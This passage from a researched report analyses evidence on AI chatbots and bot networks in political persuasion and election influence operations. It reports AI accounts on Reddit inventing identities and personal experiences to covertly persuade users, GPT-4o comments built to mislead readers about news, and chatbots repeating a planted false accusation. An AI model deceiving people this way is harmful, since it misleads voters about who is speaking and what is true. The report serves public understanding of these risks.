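| Change in views | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

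The 0.034 figure is barely distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the 1-point change in support runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7, so the change could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. The open conversation's effect was far too large to be chance, but nobody knows how long it lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned second survey after seeing how small the hidden effect was.

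### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The small effect of hidden persuasion is compatible with the large effects in earlier experiments, since Velez and colleagues also produced a large effect with people from the same sample. In a separate test before the study, the two models they used were persuasive enough to move views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in single conversations.

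Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. If a message reaches only half of a group, the average effect on the whole group is half the effect on those it reached. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of hearing the chatbot's assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who heard the argument because of the experiment:

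0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is about a fifth of 0.36. Low exposure cut the effect roughly in half, and the message's weaker effect on those who did encounter it cut it by a further factor of five. More exposure doesn't seem to have strengthened the effect much. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views moved no further.

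A couple of sentences in a conversation about something else are a weak form of persuasion. People seem to respond more when the conversation is about the subject of the argument. In another test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some of them and evenly to others. The favourable version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

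The delay before the final survey may also have mattered. Hearing the argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, compared with 0.09 among those who had one in the last week. This is consistent with an effect that fades quickly, but the researchers didn't choose who had a recent opening, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

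A company that wanted more influence could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't use it noticeably less during the study, so the prediction that a company would lose business rests only on what users said.

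Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking, and basic income divides Americans less than most election issues do. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the service during those eight weeks were about the 2026 midterms. Other features may have made persuasion harder. The researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive information.

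### Warning people about persuasion

Knowing that a chatbot may try to persuade them seems to make people more resistant. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 American participants, covering housing policy and 15 other political subjects. Before the conversation, some participants saw a short warning that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively.

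Without the warning, participants' views moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's position. The warning reduced this shift by about 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 59%. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this didn't make the warning clearly more effective. The warning had no significant effect on people's trust in AI generally.

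Suspicion of political bias has a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. A warning could therefore also make people resist a chatbot that is telling the truth. Orchinik and Rand recommend more research on how to make people discerning instead of generally sceptical.

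However, many participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues still moved towards the AI's candidate even though they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). It's also unclear how long a warning's effect lasts, since participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments had just read it.

### From a paid conversation to a reply in a feed

A bot's reply under a politician's post has few of the advantages that these chatbots had. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot typically wrote 757 words to someone who had agreed to take part and kept responding. A reader on X may see a sentence or two among opposing replies and scroll past. The Clemson network's accounts never answered people who replied to them.

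People in paid experiments are already paying attention, whereas a propaganda operation has to find people who will. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a politician's followers read a bot's reply and that it moves each of them by 0.07 standard deviations, the estimated effect of hearing the hidden argument in the study by Velez and colleagues. The average change among all followers would be 0.05 × 0.07, or 0.0035 standard deviations. Even a much more persuasive reply would have little effect overall if so few followers read it.

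A covert account has one advantage over an openly labelled chatbot, because readers are not warned that they are reading AI-written text. But the words matter as well as the apparent author. Waldron describes another experiment in which an AI's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking with a human expert. An operation posing as a person might therefore persuade someone, but only if they read its argument.

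Bots that hold real conversations would be closer to the chatbots in these experiments. The operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used AI to talk with a real activist's contacts. Someone who argues with such an account for ten minutes may be as exposed to persuasion as a paid participant. But Rand says that getting people to engage with a bot is a high bar, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that exposure may limit AI persuasion more than the choice of technique does.

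These experiments also tested one AI source at a time, so they don't measure the false consensus that a group of fake accounts might create.

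## What fake comments and planted stories do to public debate

A propaganda operation could affect an election debate without persuading anyone. A reader who finds a bot's argument unconvincing may still conclude that many people agree with it. The operation could make a minority look like a majority, so that the real majority stops speaking up, or get people talking about a subject that hurts one candidate. Publicity about bots may also do damage if it leads people to distrust comments from real people.

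### How comments signal what others think

A comment section works as a crude opinion poll, so a few fakes can mislead readers about what the public thinks. If ten people have commented on an article and are evenly split, four fake comments on one side raise that side's share from 50% to 64% (9 of 14).

In *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl showed readers forged comments on subjects that included Russia's manipulation of the 2016 US election. A few comments were enough to shift readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction. The researchers also tested three kinds of advance warning. The only one that helped rebutted the same arguments readers were about to see, and its effect soon wore off.

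Such comments may also change readers' own opinions. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian astroturfing comments to 2,353 people and reported persuasive effects. Readers could be swayed by both the argument and the apparent crowd behind it, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes to a change in opinion.

### How a few bots could silence many people

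According to a theory called the spiral of silence, people who believe they are outnumbered tend to keep quiet. Their view then looks even rarer, which silences more of those who share it. As an invented example, take 100 people who split evenly between sides A and B, and who differ in how much company they need before they will speak:

| What happens | Voices for A | Voices for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
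| Everyone speaks | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Four bots join side A | 54 | 50 | 48% |
| Five B supporters who want a share of at least 49% go quiet | 54 | 45 | 45% |
| Ten who want at least 46% go quiet | 54 | 35 | 39% |
| Ten who want at least 40% go quiet | 54 | 25 | 32% |

Nobody has changed their mind, but four bots have set off a chain that silenced 25 people.

In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues simulated this process in a computer model of a social network. In a highly polarised debate, bots that made up only 2–4% of the network could tip the apparent consensus their way in two out of three cases. The result depended on where the bots were in the network and how densely it was connected.

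That effect is smaller than it sounds. If the two sides start out equal, each would win about half the time without bots, so the bots would have raised their side's chances from roughly 50% to 67%. Position in the network also matters. The best-connected participant in the simulation determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time, whereas the Clemson network's accounts had few followers and relied on replying to politicians, and a reply near the bottom of a long thread is not in a central position. However, Keijzer and Mäs used a different simulation in *The strength of weak bots* to argue that bots with little direct contact with people can still spread falsehoods, so a lack of followers may not make bots harmless.

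The simulation by Ross and colleagues also assumes that people censor themselves when they feel outnumbered. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) provides some evidence that they do. It collected 439 responses from members of 12 Reddit communities and found that self-silencing was common, even though Reddit users can be fairly anonymous. People were more willing to share a minority opinion in communities they saw as diverse, and a fake majority could make a community look less diverse. But the survey measured how likely people said they were to speak, and didn't expose them to bots.

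*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, an observational study of climate activists on X, points to the opposite conclusion. Committed activists are probably among the hardest people to silence, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on someone who comments twice a year. But it suggests that the people who dominate political discussion might keep taking part despite the bots.

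### AI comments under news stories

In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) asked 176 Americans to judge whether political news stories were real or fake. One group saw three comments by earlier participants under each story. A second group also saw three comments by GPT-4o, and a third saw three GPT-4o replies to the human comments. GPT-4o always argued that real stories were fake and fake stories were real.

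The table shows how much worse the two groups did than people who saw only human comments, in standard deviations:

| | With AI comments | With AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of individual judgements | 0.24 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Each person's overall ability to tell real from fake | 0.61 lower | 0.73 lower |
| Willingness to share real news | 0.44 lower | 0.19 lower |

The second row has larger numbers than the first partly because a person's overall score averages out the luck in single guesses. The comments made people less willing to share true stories but didn't change their willingness to share fake ones.

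The damage was concentrated in stories that clashed with the participant's politics. Lu and colleagues suggest that the AI comments on these stories supported what people already wanted to believe. That explanation makes sense for real stories, since a comment calling one fake gives people an excuse to dismiss unwelcome news. It doesn't fit fake stories, where the AI comments supported claims that participants would have preferred to reject.

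Several features of the experiment favoured the bots. They wrote half the comments participants saw, and the researchers had chosen stories that people found hard to judge. No group saw misleading comments written by humans, so the experiment can't show whether AI is better at this than a paid commenter. It does add evidence that a handful of machine-written comments can affect how people judge the story above them.

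AI text can also change a discussion when nobody is trying to mislead. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), researchers gave people on an experimental discussion site various AI writing tools. The tools increased the amount of content, but participants thought it was lower in quality, and the human conversation in a thread got worse once AI text had entered it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) placed AI agents in groups of people who were developing shared expressions. Groups with a high proportion of agents agreed strongly, but on more abstract and less informative wording, and people in these groups were the least resistant to the agents' wording. The experiment wasn't about political opinions, but an outsider might have mistaken the result for an agreement that people had reached by themselves.

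### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, without the users' consent. The study is the closest thing to a field test of covert AI comments. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

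The researchers summarised their early results in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The chosen reply usually appeared about 15 minutes later.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | Margin of error |
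|---|---|---|
| AI that also knew the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas before | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The draft's design can't support its claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, while the AI answered posts that had passed the researchers' filter. The human rate is also an average over everyone who commented. If 30 people answer a post and one of them changes the poster's mind, the human rate is about 3%, even though the poster was persuaded. The researchers also had no comparison group of posts without an AI comment, so they couldn't tell how many posters would have changed their minds anyway.

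The random assignment does allow a fair comparison between the three kinds of AI. Personal details made almost no difference, which agrees with Argyle and colleagues' experiments on tailored messages.

Missing posts are another problem. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. Posters who leave a discussion up may be the ones who enjoyed it and awarded deltas. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That count presumably includes many comments the draft left out, and it suggests the draft's sample was favourable.

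Even at face value, the deltas are weak evidence about the effect of false majorities. Reddit later let the community's moderators release an archive of the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). It contains 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so posters almost always faced a single AI account rather than a crowd. The posters had also asked strangers to challenge their views, and the typical AI reply was 226 words long. Velez and colleagues tested their hidden chatbot on people who hadn't asked for an argument, and it had very little effect.

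The archive is more useful as a record of how covert AI accounts behave when instructed to persuade. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or background, and 65% appealed to personal experience. An AI has no such experience, so these claims were invented and misled readers about whose testimony they were weighing. But the archive doesn't record which model or instructions produced each comment, so it can't show whether the invented identities made the comments more persuasive. According to the draft, users never suggested that AI might have written the comments.

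The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study deeply wrong. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the research but gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers dropped the study because of the ethical objections, not because anyone had found an error in the numbers. Without a full paper, outsiders can judge the results only from the short draft.

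### Invented stories about Zelensky

Influence operations can also try to choose what people argue about. Researchers call this agenda setting, and they can measure it more directly than persuasion because there is a record of what people discuss.

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that has spread invented stories in the West since 2023. It is believed to include former employees of Prigozhin's troll factory, and it has been linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). It uses "narrative laundering", moving a false story through a series of outlets until its origin is hidden. One story claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery and got a shop employee fired. It appeared on a Nigerian news site and other African sites before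 spreading on social media (Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*).

Unlike the reply bots, Storm-1516 relies on paid influencers who already have large followings. Viginum, the French government's unit for detecting foreign interference online, examined 77 of the operation's stories and found no widespread use of bot networks to promote them. Storm-1516 is therefore evidence about covert propaganda in general rather than about automated comments.

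Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, studied 11 of its stories from July 2023 to December 2024. All of them accused the Zelenskys of buying luxuries, including yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti sports car. These stories suited the researchers because of their vocabulary. As Linvill explains in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, nobody used the word "Cartier" in connection with Zelensky before the Russians did, and nobody could discuss the story without it. The researchers could therefore measure the story's share of the conversation with two counts:

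share = posts that mention both Zelensky and "Cartier" / all posts that mention Zelensky

The researchers could get post counts from a commercial monitoring service, so they didn't need to read millions of posts, which X makes difficult. For each story, they compared post counts and Google searches in the four weeks before its release with those in the week of release and the four weeks after.

The keyword count has a weakness, since a post that mocks or debunks the story also contains the word. The stories might also have replaced other accusations without adding any. The researchers therefore had a language model read 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple and pick out those that accused Zelensky of corruption or implied it. The table gives the average level before each release and the change afterwards, in percentage points:

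| | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |
| Four weeks later | +0.3* | +0.7* | +0.3* |

*\* Too small or too uncertain to distinguish from no change.*

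In the week after its release, an invented story took up about 8% of conversation about Zelensky on X. People posted about him and his wife roughly 75,000 times a day on average, so 8% would be about 40,000 posts a week. Journalists debunked nearly every story, often quickly, but the fact-checks barely showed up in the conversation. Only 0.3% of the sampled posts rebutted claims of corruption, while 10.3% supported them.

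This is strong evidence that the operation caused the talk, because people were very unlikely to start discussing Zelensky and Bugattis for some other reason in the same week that the false Bugatti story appeared. The evidence is a little weaker for talk about corruption in general, because the operators could have released stories when the subject was already in the news.

To test whether the extra posts came from bots, Warren and colleagues removed the 20% of posts from accounts with the fewest followers, and the effects were similar or larger. This test is crude because fake accounts can buy followers. The Google figures are more reassuring because they suggest that real people looked the stories up, though they may have been checking the claims, so a search isn't a sign of belief.

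The effect was also brief, with talk of corruption back to normal a week later. An increase of 6.8 points in 11 weeks out of 78 averages about 1 point over the whole period (11 × 6.8 / 78 = 0.96), so about 11% of posts implied corruption instead of about 10%. Warren and colleagues point out that these stories were only 17% of the operation's known output. They estimate that if the rest did equally well, Storm-1516 influenced 7–10% of the conversation about its chosen subjects throughout the 18 months. That is a large assumption, because the researchers did not measure the other stories, and ones with a Bugatti or a yacht may be unusually easy to remember and repeat.

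### Talk is not belief

Someone who shares a false story about a president owning a yacht may be joking or may have disliked the president for years, so the post doesn't show that the story changed their mind. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that AI makes political content easier to produce but that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult, partly because most people follow little political news. On this view, a propaganda operation can fill a conversation among political enthusiasts without changing everyone else's opinions.

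Warren and colleagues accept that earlier studies of Russian propaganda found no change in attitudes or voting, and they don't claim to have found one. One of their replies is that those studies compared people who had received an operation's messages with people who had not. If a story spreads far enough, many people in the second group will hear it from a friend or a politician, and the comparison will miss that part of the effect. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that a larger effect could exist.

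Their second reply is that planted stories may influence politicians even if voters don't believe them. Politicians use social media to learn what their supporters care about, and earlier research on Twitter found that American legislators were more likely to follow the public in choosing subjects than to lead it. A politician who sees constant talk of Ukrainian corruption may conclude that supporters are angry about it and act on that, even if few voters have changed their minds. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and argued against funding Ukraine.

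The reply is plausible, and it describes a route of influence that voter surveys would miss. But Greene's post doesn't show that the story changed her position, since politicians also share stories that support what they already think. The study measured posts and searches rather than decisions, so researchers would still need to show that legislators who saw more of this talk voted or spoke differently because of it.

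### Bots and campaign topics in Ohio

*Social bots as agenda-builders*, a study of Ohio's 2022 elections, claims to have found a similar effect on politicians. Phillip Arceneaux of Miami University and his colleagues analysed 935,021 tweets from May to November 2022, posted by 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts and members of the public who used election keywords. They concluded that bots had amplified campaign messages, boosted negative sentiment and influenced which issues got attention, according to the University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*.

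Campaigns seemed more susceptible to the bots than the press or the public were. Arceneaux told Donaldson (2026), in *Study*, that the bots "elbowed the campaigns into talking about this more than maybe they wanted to". He thinks the problem has grown as AI has matured, but the tweets in the study predate ChatGPT, so they provide no evidence on that.

Its design doesn't support such causal language. The researchers observed what bots and campaigns posted, but nobody assigned the bots' subjects at random. In June 2022, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion. Bots, newspapers and candidates would all have talked more about abortion after that, and the bots might have done so first because software reacts quickly. The Storm-1516 study largely avoids this problem, because no real event could have made everyone discuss an invented purchase at once.

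The Ohio result also depends on correctly identifying the bots. WHIO-TV reports that the researchers found 2,000 of them in data that included about 250,000 voters. If they ran a detector on that many accounts, and it wrongly flagged just 0.5% of real people, it would produce about 1,250 false alarms, and most of the "bots" would be people. The study gives reason to investigate whether bots influence what campaigns talk about, but it doesn't establish that they do.

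### Suspicion of bots and fakes

People who know that fakes exist may start to doubt real material too. Someone caught on a genuine recording can then call it a deepfake, and a politician facing genuine protests can blame bots. Researchers call this advantage for dishonest people the "liar's dividend". *AI-driven disinformation*, a policy article, warns that real grassroots campaigns may therefore struggle to be believed. It cites a 2024 survey by UNESCO and the polling company Ipsos in which most internet users worldwide felt unable to tell whether what they saw on social media was real. The survey shows widespread distrust but doesn't show that bots caused it, and the article doesn't test whether blaming fakes helps politicians.

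Elmas provides evidence that people mostly suspect established accounts of being bots. He analysed nearly 1.2 million checks that members of the public ran on Twitter accounts using Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023, excluding bulk checks by researchers and software. The median account checked was almost four years old and had 591 followers, while a typical active account was half that age and had 154. Only 4.4% of the checked accounts were less than a month old. By contrast, the state-backed reply accounts that Pote and colleagues studied had a median age of about four months.

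The accounts people checked with Botometer were also more likely to post about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions. Fans of Korean pop music, who often post repetitively and in large numbers, attracted little suspicion. One explanation is that people suspect bots because they dislike what an account advocates, rather than because its behaviour looks automated. Another is that Botometer's users, who were mostly interested in English-language accounts, rarely came across the fans.

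Only 16.5% of the checked accounts scored 0.8 or higher on Botometer, which people usually read as bot-like, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower. Botometer makes plenty of mistakes, so these aren't the true shares of bots and humans, but they suggest that many of the suspicions were wrong. Suspicions were more accurate when several people shared them. Accounts that at least five people checked on the same day had a median score of 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts, and X later suspended more of them. Among these accounts, the type that mostly replied to others scored lowest. Elmas suggests that when many people check a combative opponent, the account usually belongs to a human.

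Suspicion rose with public disputes about bots. The most people to check whether a particular account was a bot in one day was 217, who checked Elon Musk's on 5 August 2022. He was then in a legal fight over his attempt to back out of buying Twitter, which he blamed on the number of bots. Over the whole period, people made more checks in months when "twitter bots" was a popular Google search, but monthly changes in the two didn't match. News coverage may have contributed to the suspicion without immediately triggering it.

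The logs don't measure trust, and a person might check an account out of curiosity. Public accusations are a clearer sign of harm. Elmas cites research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that Twitter users increasingly called each other bots to discredit and dehumanise opponents in political arguments. People can also use the accusation to dismiss a whole crowd. In October 2022 Musk asked his followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine that many Ukrainians opposed. When the vote turned decisively against the plan, he said it was a "bot attack". Bots can vote in online polls, but outsiders could not check whether they had voted in this one.

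## How much reached voters, from 2024 to the 2026 US midterms

A fake comment can't persuade anyone or make a minority look like a majority unless real people see it. Platforms record who saw which post, but they usually publish only a view count, so researchers have to work out how many voters that number represents.

### From a view count to a number of voters

X adds a view when a logged-in user sees a post, even if the user scrolls straight past, and it may count the same person more than once. Some of the viewers are bots. Others live abroad or can't vote in the election concerned. If V is the displayed count, g is the share of views that come from real people, r is the average number of views per person and e is the share of those people who can vote in the election, then:

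voters reached = V × g × e / r

Suppose a post shows 200,000 views and 97% of them come from bots. The other 6,000 views come from real people. If each person sees the post 1.5 times on average, it has reached 4,000 people, and if half of them can vote, it has reached 2,000 voters. If all 200,000 views had come from real people, it would have reached about 67,000 voters.

The count can also be too low, because it covers only one post. People may see a copy that someone else uploaded, a screenshot in a private group or a news report about it. Other measures fill some of these gaps but have problems of their own:

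| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, replies and reposts | Some accounts reacted | Operators can buy them, and most real readers leave none |
| Followers | How large the audience could be | Many never see a particular post, and some are fake |
| Advertising spending | How much exposure a campaign bought | Prices vary, and the same people may see an advertisement many times |
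| Surveys | What people remember seeing on any platform | People forget, and may not have recognised a fake |
| Volunteers' browsing records | What appeared on their screens | Volunteers may be unusual, and phone apps are hard to record |

### Bots that watched fake celebrity videos

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake videos before the midterms. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes the report. Since early September, X accounts had been posting AI-generated clips in which stars such as Cher, Julia Roberts and Robert De Niro seemed to criticise Democrats. Scores of other clips made false accusations against Democratic candidates.

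Antibot4Navalny, the research group that also studied the PromptPasta network, had already found 16 of the celebrity videos. They carried CNN's logo and urged people not to vote for Democrats, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Matryoshka is a Russian-linked bot network that specialises in imitating news outlets. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes also blamed Russia for an online campaign to discredit congressional candidates. Both are Democrats with a political interest in exposing it, but they also sit on the intelligence committees and have access to classified information.

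Matryoshka's posts jumped to 200,000 views in the first hour and then levelled off, according to Antibot4Navalny's findings as summarised in The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage. This pattern is suspicious because a post that people pass on usually keeps gaining views for longer, as each new group of followers sees it. The comparison also cites a Mother Jones report that one of the posts had probably reached only a few thousand real users. If it reached 4,000 people and each saw it once, 98% of the 200,000 views were fake, but only X has the records to check the true number.

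Fake engagement is easy to buy. In one round of test purchases, NATO StratCom COE bought over 100,000 units of engagement, delivered by more than 30,000 fake accounts on seven platforms. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the accounts the researchers identified, the highest rate the centre had recorded.

Inflated numbers may still help an operation by making a video look popular, leading the platform's software to recommend it, or impressing whoever is paying the operators. They can also draw news coverage, which may have shown the celebrity clips to more real people than the original posts did, though with a warning that the clips were fake.

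Before Colombia's parliamentary elections of 8 March 2026, a network of 176 inauthentic accounts on X spread thousands of links to other platforms, posting about once a minute day and night. Some of the material attacked President Gustavo Petro, some supported him, and some had nothing to do with Colombia. *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026), a report by the online network analysis company Graphika, concludes that the network added noise and made partisan content appear to reach more people than it did. Graphika did not measure how many Colombians saw the material.

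In Moldova, investigators found 128 TikTok accounts that had published about 2,000 clips containing disinformation or inflammatory material before the country's 2025 parliamentary election. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* describes one bot-like account that had posted 140 comments in the weeks before publication, 69 of them on videos from two accounts that published AI-generated clips. Such comments make the videos appear to have an audience. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 YouTube channels and a blog that the company removed in October 2025 for Russian-linked campaigns against Moldova. The number of channels removed doesn't show how many Moldovans had watched them.

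Matryoshka's operators continued despite their small real audience in America. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that, before Spain's election of 29 November 2026, the network spread claims that aid to Ukraine was ruining European economies and that voting could not improve matters. This persistence is weak evidence of success, since superiors may judge the operators by their output or by the same inflated view counts.

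### The 2024 baseline

At the end of 2024, Meta reported that AI content about elections and politics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. This is evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would be widespread on Facebook and Instagram, but it is a poor measure of AI-written comments, because fact-checkers rate factual claims. They would have nothing to check in a comment like "I'm voting for her because she understands people like us", even if a language model wrote it and a fake account posted it.

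The figure has other gaps. Fact-checkers could examine only a fraction of what people posted, and they may not have recognised well-made AI content. Meta exempted politicians' own posts and advertisements from fact-checking. The figure also excludes other platforms, including TikTok, which was central to the dispute over Romania's annulled presidential vote.

AI content's share of posts can also differ from its share of views. Suppose fact-checkers rate 1,000 false posts, of which eight are AI-generated. If each of those eight gets 500,000 views and each of the others gets 10,000, AI content makes up 0.8% of the posts but 29% of the views. The AI-generated posts could equally get fewer views than the others, and we can't tell which happened from Meta's figure. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, so there is no comparable figure for the midterms.

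Other evidence from 2024 points to a lot of activity but modest reach. The replies the Clemson researchers found typically had several dozen views each. In the last hours of the presidential campaign, fake videos on X imitated the FBI and news organisations and alleged election fraud. A Chinese bot network amplified them, according to DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024). DFRLab linked the videos to a Russian campaign called Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka. The use of bots to make Russian fakes look widely shared therefore predates 2026.

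### Fake voters and influencers in 2026

The long-running Chinese operation Spamouflage returned for the midterms with accounts that posed as American voters. Graphika found them on X questioning the integrity of elections and the legitimacy of American democracy, with much the same tactics as in 2024. One had attacked Democratic leaders during the government shutdown of October 2025. Four others with a history of Spamouflage activity now amplified personas styled as Trump supporters. A Chinese Embassy spokesman denied any interference, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

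The largest account that Graphika described had more than 200,000 followers, but it presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked or bought it. People who followed it for its original subject may have little interest in an American election and no vote in it, so its follower count is a poor measure of its reach among voters.

Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told the Associated Press there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He described Spamouflage as bad at imitating Americans and more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora into silence. His opinion deserves weight because he has tracked the operation closely, but it is not a measurement of what voters saw or did.

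In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted that American data centres raised household electricity bills and strained the grid. X described these 200 as suspected inauthentic Chinese accounts and said it had suspended those that broke its rules. It gave no figures for reach or engagement and did not explain what the other accounts were doing, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, so the 200,000 total should not be read as the size of a political campaign. Many Americans already worried about data centres and their electricity bills, so any effect of the 200 accounts would be very hard to isolate.

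Other fake accounts promoted Trump through AI-generated influencers. The New York Times found at least 304 on TikTok between January and the spring or summer campaign, and researchers at Purdue University and Alethea found about 20 more, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Neither these account counts nor Cyabra's estimate for replies in Georgia measures how many people saw the content.

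Real performers may find an audience more easily. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a business in which "ghost creators" make nearly identical, sensational videos attacking Democrats and reach millions of viewers. Paid actors perform scripts that AI helps write.

### The Talarico video and the chatbots that repeated it

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

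The article doesn't explain how anyone counted those people. X displays views, so the number of separate viewers was probably lower, and the celebrity videos show that bots can account for most of a total. Even on the generous assumption that half of the 850,000 were different Texas voters, the post would have reached about 2% of the state's more than 18 million registered voters. But the figure leaves out copies of the video and people who heard the accusation elsewhere.

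Some people may have heard it from an AI system. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked about it. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, blames a "data void", a period when people are asking about a new claim but reliable sources haven't yet covered it. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

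Brandt argues that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but NewsGuard's test shows only that the systems gave false answers, not how many voters received one. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Far fewer would have asked about Talarico during those hours. However, the survey may miss some exposure, because an AI Overview can appear above ordinary search results without anyone asking for it.

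The people who did ask had probably heard the rumour and wanted to check it. A false confirmation could do them more harm than the original video, since they had been suspicious enough to look for a second source. Warren and colleagues found that invented stories about the Zelenskys also led to a rise in Google searches, so a planted story could realistically gain credibility this way.

Bode and Groome describe more encouraging tests, in which chatbots usually rejected election conspiracy theories and gave accurate answers to most questions about how to vote. But a chatbot can find plenty of reliable material on established conspiracy theories and voting rules, but not on an accusation made the previous evening. Good results on those tests therefore don't show that a chatbot can handle a new fake.

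### AI advertisements that campaigns paid for

The best figures on open campaign use come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a Wesleyan University project that tracks political advertising. It had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May 2026 and 164 by early September, when spending on them was just under $80 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the count was 220 by mid-October. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that spending in the 2024 cycle was only $50,000.

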